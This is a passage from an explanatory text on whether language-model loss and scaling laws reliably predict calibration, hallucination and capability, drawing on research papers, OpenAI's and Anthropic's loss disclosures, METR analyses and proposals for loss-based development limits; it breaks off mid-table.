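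OpenAI compared GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training, using the probabilities it assigned to answer letters on part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The pretrained model's confidence generally matched its chance of being right. The post-trained model was significantly worse calibrated, although both versions did about equally well on multiple-choice exams. Calibration also differed between generations of models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on questions from US medical licensing exams. Answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96 were right 93 percent of the time, but GPT-3.5's answers with similar probabilities were right only 55 percent of the time.

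### Why log loss produces calibration

Suppose a model assigns 90 percent to a group of answers of which only 70 percent are right. Its average log loss on whether each answer is right is −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1, or 0.76 nats. Lowering the confidence to 70 percent would reduce the loss to 0.61 nats, the minimum for this group. Log loss and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true frequency.

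*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based only on its confidence would lower its expected loss. The best such adjustment replaces each level of confidence with the actual frequency of the outcome at that level, and in a calibrated model the two are already equal. The paper also proves that if smooth adjustments could improve a model only slightly, the model must be close to calibrated. A calibrated model can still be a poor predictor, like a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning.

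The theorem does not guarantee that training reaches this point. Błasiok and colleagues expect thorough training of a deep network to find such an adjustment, because a few extra layers can carry it out, but they offer this as a heuristic argument. Simpler models can fail to reach this point. Suppose an event never happens when x is below −1, happens half the time when x is between −1 and 1, and always happens when x is above 1. Logistic regression can only fit an S-shaped curve. Even the curve with the lowest possible loss rises from below one half to above it between −1 and 1, so nearly all of its probabilities in that range are wrong.

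The same reasoning explains the overconfident classifiers of 2017. Calibration on new data requires a low loss on new data. Those networks were trained on small datasets until they fitted them almost perfectly, and by then lowering the training loss no longer lowered the test loss. Many language models are trained on most of their text only once, so their training and test losses stay close together.

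Log loss is computed on tokens, but users care about answers, and "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics questions, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with fewer than 1 billion parameters. Their calibration error was unrelated to their accuracy.

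In Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, a model can adjust its confidence in an answer only if it can predict, before the first token, how likely it is to end up giving that answer. Written reasoning breaks this condition because the answer depends on steps the model has not yet worked through. On grade-school math problems, pretrained models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Models whose distributions were easier to predict were better calibrated. This test doesn't use the correct answers, so researchers can use it to predict calibration before grading any responses.

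### What post-training changes

Reinforcement learning often rewards a model only for giving a right answer, which is not a proper scoring rule for its probabilities. Suppose that on questions of a certain kind, option A is right 60 percent of the time, B 20 percent, and C and D 10 percent each. Log loss is lowest when the model assigns those probabilities. A model that samples its answers from those probabilities is right 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 42 percent of the time. If it always answers A, it is right 60 percent of the time, so the reward pushes the probability of A toward 100 percent.

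Kadavath and colleagues found such miscalibration in a post-trained version of their models, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three different question sets. A single temperature is enough if training has raised all the probabilities to the same power and rescaled them. For example, raising 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent to the power 2.5 and rescaling the results to add up to 100 percent gives about 92, 6, 1 and 1 percent. A temperature of 2.5 exactly reverses this. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct.

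Nakkiran and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, testing three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The pretrained version and a version further trained to imitate example answers both used log loss, and both were fairly well calibrated. The third version was then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favor the answer that people preferred in each of many pairs. It was significantly miscalibrated, as they had expected from the theory.

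Post-training does not always harm calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found a lower ECE in post-trained Qwen3 models than in their pretrained versions, across model sizes and with three ways of measuring confidence. This is consistent with the theory, in which post-training removes the reason to expect calibration but does not necessarily make it worse. Harm to calibration from post-training is therefore another trend that depends on the training recipe.

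### Calibration and false statements

A calibrated pretrained model has to produce some falsehoods, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it has not seen. If the training text usually gives a date after "was born on", a model that matches the text also gives a date, and for an unfamiliar person the date is almost always wrong. Let s be the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. Alan Turing used such a share to estimate the chance that the next example will be new. For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues proved that with at least 99 percent probability

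error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

W is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. To find δ, one takes all the responses to which the model assigns more than a certain probability and compares how often they occur in its output and in the training text. Kalai and colleagues showed that δ is also the slope of the log loss as the probabilities of those responses are scaled up or down together, so δ is zero when the loss is at a minimum.

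If 20 percent of a million birthday statements appear once, and δ is zero, the lower bound on the error rate is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.118, or about 8 percent. With 100 million statements it is 18 percent. The paper's rule of thumb, that a pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of these birthdays wrong, holds only when the number of statements is very large.

*Innovation* (2026) points out a limitation of the framework in which Kalai and Santosh Vempala first derived a bound of this kind. The framework defines a fact as a statement the source of the training text could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The framework also doesn't include prompts, which the 2025 paper adds.

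Another objection is that δ concerns how often a model produces each response, while calibration usually concerns its confidence in an answer. A model that replies "I don't know" about every unfamiliar birthday has a high δ, but its confidence in its other answers can still match their accuracy. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that developers must choose between truthful models and models with reliable confidence. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no post-training.

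"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes much of the hallucination that remains after post-training to grading. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviews give no credit for "I don't know", so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The paper proposes stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, a right one earns 1 and abstaining scores 0, a model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 9(1 − p) if it answers, which is better than abstaining only when p is above 0.9.

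### Confidence in recent models

Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found none in the reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They also warn that token probabilities and confidence stated in words are not interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on the other.

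Researchers outside OpenAI have found that token probabilities often cluster near 1. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini returned a confidence of 1.0 on 45.7 percent of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7 percent. Rescaling can still improve calibration. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) adjusted GPT-4o's confidence using a much smaller pretrained model as the reference, which reduced the expected calibration error from 21.2 to 7.0 percent.

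*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models by asking them to answer 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and give a probability for each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and always stating 25 percent would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort, so more reasoning helped only up to a point. These scores reflect accuracy as well as calibration, so they do not rank the models by calibration alone.

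Many reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes models trained this way as systematically overconfident. Their stated confidence also clusters on the same few values for right and wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, before any calibration training, a model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well than its token probabilities do. The token probabilities therefore contain information about likely errors that the stated confidence leaves out.

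One remedy is to put a proper score back into the reward. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a method called RLCR, which adds a Brier score for the stated confidence q to the usual reward for a right answer. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore gains by being more accurate and by stating its accuracy correctly.

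In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model given calibration training stated low confidence in most of the answers it still got wrong, and its reasoning was no less accurate than before. But *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* found that stated confidence values still cluster after RLCR and similar training. The method it proposes, CREDO, had the best accuracy and calibration in its tests on mathematics and code.

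### Good on average, wrong on arithmetic

In the table of 20 predictions, the ten answers with a confidence of 0.8 add nothing to the ECE, because eight of them are right. Suppose five of the ten are about geography and all five are right, while the other five are about arithmetic and only three are right. A user who asks only about arithmetic gets twice as many wrong answers as the confidence implies.

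A model's calibration can vary with the kind of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling particular words from books, but slightly underconfident on questions that only someone present at a certain place and time could answer. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. After training on trivia, its predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions but uniformly low on a story-completion task, where its Brier score was 0.431. When the training included that task and two others, the score improved to 0.108.

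*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) measures calibration separately for each topic and reports the result for the worst topic alongside the average. This kind of audit covers only the groups that its designers define.

### Two candidate laws

The 2017 trend, that larger and more accurate networks are more overconfident, fails the five tests. Size and accuracy are not *sufficient* to predict calibration, because Vision Transformers and ResNets of equal accuracy differ in calibration. The trend is not *path independent*, because post-training can change a model's calibration while its size and exam scores stay about the same. Its slope did not *transfer* to new architectures, and its direction changed on altered images. Nobody had *stated a domain* that excluded these cases. The trend did predict the effect of one *intervention*, making a ResNet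 deeper or wider, but temperature scaling removed most of that effect.

A better candidate is the conditional statement that a model near the minimum of a proper loss is calibrated on the data where that loss is measured. It has no constants to fit, specifies its domain, and applies however the model reached the minimum. But it predicts little by itself, because checking that no adjustment would lower the loss takes the same graded answers as measuring calibration. To forecast calibration, we must also assume that ordinary pretraining gets close enough to the minimum. That assumption held for nearly all the pretrained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested without written reasoning.

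The statement correctly implied that intervening with DPO could break the Mistral model's calibration, and it explains why adding a Brier score to the reward helps. But it doesn't give the size of either effect, so a developer planning a new round of post-training still has to measure the ECE afterwards, separately for each kind of question that matters.

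## Does a model's loss determine what it can do?

Models trained on the same text to the same loss do about equally well on tasks, on average, whatever their size. Models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability if their training text or post-training differs. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on a broad index of capability, although their pretraining losses differed by only about 0.002 nats.

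Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but people usually want to know what the model can do, such as whether it can repair a program or pass a medical exam. A forecast of loss would answer that question if loss were a state variable for ability, meaning that any two models with the same loss had the same abilities, however they reached that loss.

### Different sizes, equal losses

Under the Chinchilla law, many combinations of model size and training data give the same loss. With the constants from Besiroglu's replication, a model with 7 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens should reach a loss of 2.08 nats, and so should a model with 30 billion parameters and about 190 billion tokens. The two might still differ in what they can do. The small model trained on about five times as much text, so it might recall more facts, while the large one might be better at problems that take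 many steps.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer. They tested the models repeatedly during training on 12 sets of questions, ranging from trivia and reading comprehension to school mathematics. The larger models did better at the same number of training tokens, but all three sizes had nearly the same scores at the same loss. Du and colleagues then trained 28 smaller models with various sizes and amounts of data, and found the same pattern. On some of the tests, models of every size did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats.

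Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) used the relation for forecasting in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text. For each collection, the share of wrong answers, averaged over a group of tasks, followed this formula:

error = ε − k·e^(−γL)

L is the loss, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. When the loss is very high, the last term nearly vanishes and the error is close to ε. As the loss falls, each equal reduction lowers the error by more. For example, if ε is 0.75, k is 2 and γ is 0.7, lowering the loss from 3.5 to 3.0 nats cuts the error by 7 percentage points, and lowering it from 3.0 to 2.5 nats cuts it by another 10.

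A developer can therefore forecast a model's error rate in two steps. A scaling law predicts the loss from the model's size and data, and Gadre's formula converts the loss into an error rate. Gadre and colleagues used this method to forecast the average error of two larger runs from models trained with 20 times less compute. The forecasts were accurate for the average of 17 tasks but often poor for individual tasks. It also helped that the 17 were tasks on which a small model already did clearly better than chance.

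In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues again found that models of different sizes with the same loss get similar scores when the data is fixed.

The quantization model of scaling is far from established, but it would explain why Du's models performed alike at the same loss and why models trained on different text might not. If networks learn the most frequently used skills first, each value of the loss corresponds to a certain number of skills. Two networks with the same loss have therefore learned the same skills, whether size or data limited them. Training on different text changes the order of the skills, so the same loss can correspond to a different set.

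### Irregular curves

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at all 46 tasks on which Gadre's team had tested its models. They counted a task as predictable if the scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as the exponential in Gadre's formula. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, met this standard. They sorted irregular scaling into five categories:

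- *Inverse*: scores get worse as the loss falls.
- *Nonmonotonic*: scores change direction, for example by falling and then rising.
- *Noisy*: scores improve overall, but individual models lie far from the trend.
- *Trendless*: scores show no visible relation to the loss.
- *Breakthrough*: scores stay flat and then rise steeply, so the early models give little warning of the rise.

Some of these categories are compatible with loss being a state variable. A state variable has to determine the outcome, but the relation can have any shape. Water at atmospheric pressure gets denser as it cools to 4 °C and less dense as it cools further, yet its temperature still determines its density. Likewise, on a task with inverse, nonmonotonic or breakthrough scaling, two models with the same loss may still have the same score. The irregular shape makes it hard for developers to extrapolate from small models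 to large ones, which is a serious problem, but it doesn't show that loss fails to determine the score.

Tasks where scores are noisy or show no trend with loss are stronger evidence against the idea that loss alone determines what a model can do, because models with similar losses get different scores on them. Some of this scatter probably comes from the tests. If a model gets half of 100 questions right, chance alone gives its score a standard error of 5 percentage points. Scores also show no trend when models are guessing, and many of these models may have been guessing on hard tasks, since none had more than 7 billion parameters.

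Another of the paper's results is harder to explain away. Researchers measure loss on a particular validation text, and Lourie, Hu and Cho found that changing this text could reverse which training corpus looked better. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| Training text | Loss on web pages | Loss on code | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly web pages | 2.8 | 1.6 | 60% |
| Web pages and much code | 3.0 | 1.2 | 60% |

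When loss is measured on web pages, the second model reaches a score of 60 percent at a higher loss than the first, so its training text seems to produce more ability at any given loss. When loss is measured on code, the first model has the higher loss at that score, so its training text seems to produce more. The ranking of two models by loss can thus depend on the validation text, whereas any good thermometer gives the same ranking of two gases by temperature. A relation between loss and ability therefore applies only to the validation text on which researchers established it.

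Even when the training text is fixed, loss may not determine what a model can do. Hong Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained networks on simplified artificial data until they reached the lowest possible loss. The networks still differed on later tasks, depending on their size, the training algorithm, and how long training continued after the loss had stopped falling. Those that did better had lower sharpness. Real language models usually stop well short of the lowest possible loss, so the effect may be small for them. In Du's experiments, it was too small to separate models of different sizes.

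### OpenAI's record since GPT-3.5

Developers of the most capable models rarely publish those models' losses. On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released figures going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of text.

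Compression and prediction are equivalent because an efficient code uses fewer bits for tokens to which the model assigns higher probability. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A model with a loss of 0.99 nats per token could therefore compress the text to 1.43 bits per token, and one with a loss of 0.76 could compress it to 1.10 bits.

OpenAI measured the published losses of its base models on a fixed, held-out set of its own code. Code is more predictable than most prose, so these losses can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94 nats. The table's losses come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column gives the probability a model would have to assign to every correct token to get that loss.

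| | Loss (nats) | Perplexity | Equivalent constant probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% |

People matched abilities to these losses only after the models existed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which losses. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 can be tested against future models, but it is imprecise because "transformative" is vague.

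METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, analyzed the losses of OpenAI's 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work, gives a range of four to ten for this ratio, depending on how the trend is fitted. Forecasts depend heavily on which trend one uses, since getting from 0.76 to 0.69 nats would take about five months at the faster rate and more than three years at the slower one.

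The average of 0.022 also covers a long plateau. Most of the early decline came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when the loss fell by 0.08 nats. Over the next two years, up to o3, it fell by less than 0.01 nats more.

An ordinary scaling law predicts a gradual slowdown in how fast the loss falls. If compute quadruples every year and the loss above the floor is proportional to compute^−0.18, that part of the loss shrinks by 22 percent a year. Starting from 0.30 nats, it would fall by 0.066 in the first year, 0.052 in the second and 0.040 in the third. A sudden sevenfold acceleration therefore needs another explanation, such as a jump in compute, a better recipe, or training text that more closely resembles the test text.

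One possible explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) cites a public remark by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, brought together two years of research. gw also describes it as common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. On this account, once OpenAI had solved the problem, it could apply the accumulated improvements and use its idle capacity for several larger runs in quick succession. GPT-6.2 came about five or six months after Spud, which is enough time if the largest runs take three to four months, as outsiders usually estimate. gw doesn't claim the account is certain, but considers it the null hypothesis and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

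Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its own loss curve on December 4, and comparing it with OpenAI's gives the catch-up account some support. Techkoll reports that METR then updated its analysis. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. A delay at OpenAI would explain the difference between the two companies, but not why Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster.

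Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for a graph of loss against compute, which would help settle the matter. If the 2026 models lie on the old curve, OpenAI just used more compute, and if they lie below it, the recipe improved. The published graph doesn't show which happened because it plots loss against release date, so it is also not a scaling law in the usual sense. If the catch-up account is right, the fast decline should slow once the old improvements and the spare capacity are used up, so the next few models will help test it.

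A change of tokenizer may have distorted the measurements. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer and GPT-4o another, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the difference. Suppose two models compress a passage equally well, to 225 nats in total. The loss is 0.90 nats per token if the tokenizer cuts the passage into 250 tokens, but 0.98 if it cuts it into 230 longer ones. A switch to longer tokens would therefore mask some real progress, and part of the plateau could be an artifact. The switch would explain less of the steep fall in 2026, which came two years later.

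OpenAI acknowledges that it has little held-out data. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, worries that the shape of the graph comes from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. Ord also objects that OpenAI tests its models on code, and because developers have trained recent models more heavily on code, the loss on code could fall faster than the loss on other text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov checked this for models with public weights by measuring their losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, so the choice of text made little difference to the results. This is reassuring about code in general, but it cannot rule out a problem with OpenAI's test set.

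### Large gains at a constant loss

The same disclosures contain the clearest evidence that loss does not determine ability. Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 study at OpenAI established power laws for language models, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the article in which Anthropic released its curve, Kaplan (2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Kaplan, large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased what models can do but hardly changed their loss.

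The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces the examples. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale:

| | Pretraining loss (nats) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the same scores for GPT-4o and o3 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, the research institute that publishes the original index, puts o3 two points lower, at 147, and o1 at 143. This difference does not affect the conclusion.

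Loss does not determine what a model can do. GPT-4.5 has a loss 0.026 nats lower than o3's but scores 12 points worse. According to oaoage, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Loss still seems to matter between models with similar post-training. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without writing out long reasoning first, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores 10 points higher. One pair of models isn't enough to establish a rule, but this result is consistent with what Du and Gadre found in base models.

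OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI reports that this written reasoning does not lower perplexity. The loss only measures how well a model predicts existing text, so it doesn't measure how much an answer improves after several thousand tokens of reasoning. Raschka separates three contributions to performance: pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness, the software around the model, lets the model apply it. The loss measures only the result of pretraining.

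The timing of the trends supports the same conclusion. According to a late 2026 comment in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the capability scores of OpenAI's best models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, even though OpenAI's loss was almost flat at the time. In 2026 the loss began to fall steeply, with no corresponding change in the trend of the capability indices.

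Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a research note of December 5, 2026. Loss probably tracks some aspects of intelligence, so a break in its trend should have shown up in the Epoch index and in METR's own. But models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so they reflect both lower loss and better use of tokens. The researchers think the balance between these two kinds of progress has changed over time at OpenAI.

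For example, suppose an index rises by 14 points every year. In one year, 12 of those points might come from better use of output tokens and 2 from lower loss. In the next year, the shares might be reversed. The loss would fall much faster in the second year, but the index would rise at the same rate.

METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports. The explanation requires gains from output tokens to have shrunk at about the time gains from pretraining grew, which would be something of a coincidence. Researchers could test it by giving every model the same limit on output tokens. With a low limit, scores should follow the loss more closely, and the 2026 break should become visible.

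### A second variable

Ivanov estimated how much of the progress in capability happens at a constant loss. The study covers 19 reasoning models with public weights, from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. After correcting the base models' losses for differences in tokenizers, Ivanov predicted each finished model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and its base model's loss.

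The two variables together accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. A model released 18 months after another with the same base loss would therefore score about 10 points higher on average. The best models with public weights improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52 percent as fast as progress overall, with an interval from 35 to 75 percent.

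Release date plays a role in Ivanov's formula like that of van der Waals's variable for clustering, but it is a poor state variable because the date itself has no effect on a model. It stands for everything developers learned between releases, mainly about post-training, so it would give the wrong answer for a company that released a new model with old methods. The relation is also based on only 19 models. Restricting it to one company's models changed the result more than other checks did, though 52 percent stayed within the margin of error.

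### Limits based on loss

Pachocki wants to use loss for safety standards, so the relation between loss and ability has become a policy question. Developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. In Kaplan's summary, each developer would commit not to cross a limit until it reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior.

Loss has advantages for this purpose. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Scaling laws predict loss from much smaller runs, so a developer could tell in advance whether a planned model was likely to cross a limit, whereas it can test abilities only once a model exists. A limit on loss also covers improvements in efficiency, while a limit on compute would let developers keep making stronger models by using the same compute more efficiently. One person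 Mowshowitz quotes prefers perplexity to compute for that reason. Ajeya Cotra of METR also called perplexity a natural measure to track in many schemes for pacing AI development.

According to oaoage's summary, Kaplan sees three drawbacks to limiting a model's loss. The loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change the loss by changing how they set up training or format the test. A limit would also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than better pretraining. Lorica notes another problem, raised by Anthropic, which is that developers could use a pause to find better ways to train models.

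Ivanov gives an extreme example of how to manipulate a model's loss. A model that never outputs the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so the model's loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, however capable it is. A developer could use a subtler version of this trick to stay on the permitted side of a limit on loss. This would change the loss without changing the capabilities that people use it to predict.

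Honest compliance would not stop progress either. If Ivanov's result applied to the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, since about half the improvement happens at a fixed loss. Ivanov thinks halving it might still be worthwhile, or even the right amount. But the 52 percent estimate comes from a period when developers were free to improve both pretraining and post-training. A limit would give them a reason to move people and computers into post-training, which might speed up progress at a fixed loss. Ivanov acknowledges that the estimate may not hold under such a limit. Cartwright's examples raise the same difficulty for physical laws.

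A common limit would also require developers to measure loss the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure it on their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two losses fall but not their values. Mowshowitz argues that the path of each company's loss over time would be informative enough to start with. A shared test would make the values comparable if every developer kept the test's text out of its training data.

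Anthropic proposes to track several measures instead, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. These measures relate more directly to the risks that a limit is meant to control, but two of them concern behavior and its effects, for which nobody has anything like a scaling law.

### What has to stay fixed

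Loss determines ability, to a good approximation, among models with the same training text, tokenizer and general architecture. This holds only when researchers measure every model's loss on the same fixed text and compare the models at the same stage of post-training, with the same limit on output tokens. Even then, loss predicts average performance across many tasks more reliably than performance on any one task.

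A developer working on a single family of models can often meet these conditions. It can then choose between the 7-billion- and 30-billion-parameter designs by cost, because their equal losses imply roughly equal scores, or use the loss to check whether a training run is progressing as expected. Someone comparing models from two companies, or from one company in different years, can almost never meet them.

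Loss alone is not enough to predict a model's test scores, just as temperature alone is not enough to determine the volume of boiling water. Researchers know roughly which other variables they need, since post-training and the use of output tokens account for the largest discrepancies. They can count output tokens, but their only agreed measure of how much a model has gained from post-training is the test scores they want to predict.

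## Why do abrupt changes and rare behaviors escape the loss curve?

The loss is an average over all the text in a test set, and a single ability or behavior usually affects too little of that text to change the loss noticeably. Two models of the same size, trained on the same data to the same loss, can therefore act differently. Some reported sudden jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring. Others are real changes inside the network, and their timing depends partly on chance. Researchers have forecast a few jumps, but only in abilities they had chosen beforehand.

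In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic explained why this is a practical problem. Developers can predict that a larger model will be better overall, which encourages them to build it, but they cannot predict which new abilities it will have.

### One token in a million

Suppose that a behavior matters for one token in every million, and that on this token one model's loss is 5 nats higher than another's. That is a large difference: if the better model gives the right token a probability of 90 percent, the other gives it 0.6 percent. The difference in average loss is

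5 nats × 1/1,000,000 = 0.000005 nats

A 5-nat difference in loss on one token in a million changes the average loss by 0.000005 nats. The Marin team's forecasts for the largest Delphi runs were off by an average of 0.018 nats, 3,600 times as much. A 5-nat difference would have to affect about one token in 280 to change the average by that amount.

Measuring the loss more precisely would hardly help. Suppose the difference between two models' losses varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 1 nat. The average difference over n tokens then has an uncertainty of 1/√n nats, so reducing the uncertainty to half of 0.000005 nats would take 160 billion tokens of test text. The result would still not reveal which behavior caused the difference, and a slight improvement elsewhere could cancel it.

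The average loss also weights each behavior by its frequency in the test text, which may have little to do with its importance. Web pages contain few working instructions for breaking into a computer network, but a model that can write them is dangerous even if only one user asks. An evaluator who collects a thousand of the relevant tokens will easily see the 5-nat difference, but first has to know which tokens to collect. The loss also doesn't show how often a model produces a rare output, so the evaluator has to sample the model's outputs to find out.

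Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, split the average loss of a small transformer into the losses on each of the 16 bits it had to predict. Each bit depended on whether the sum of a few particular input bits was odd or even. The loss on individual bits stayed flat for a long time and then fell sharply, in one case between training steps 2,500 and 3,000. With only 16 bits, these drops are still visible in the average loss. The quantization model of scaling assumes so many separate skills that the drops merge into a smooth curve.

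### All-or-nothing scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collects dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. GPT-3 models could hardly add three-digit numbers below 13 billion parameters, or four- and five-digit numbers below 175 billion.

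A flat curve before such a jump can mislead researchers. The largest GPT-3 model, given a single example, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. But the 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM, a later Google model of the same general type, did better than chance.

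Wei and colleagues warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, because better data or training can lower it. In their examples, the models that scored above chance on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, had 70 to 280 billion parameters. By 2024, a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters also scored above chance. These thresholds therefore fail the test of *transfer*, because they change with the training recipe.

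Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the abruptness usually comes from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens and counts as right only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

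| Accuracy per token | Loss per token (nats) | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
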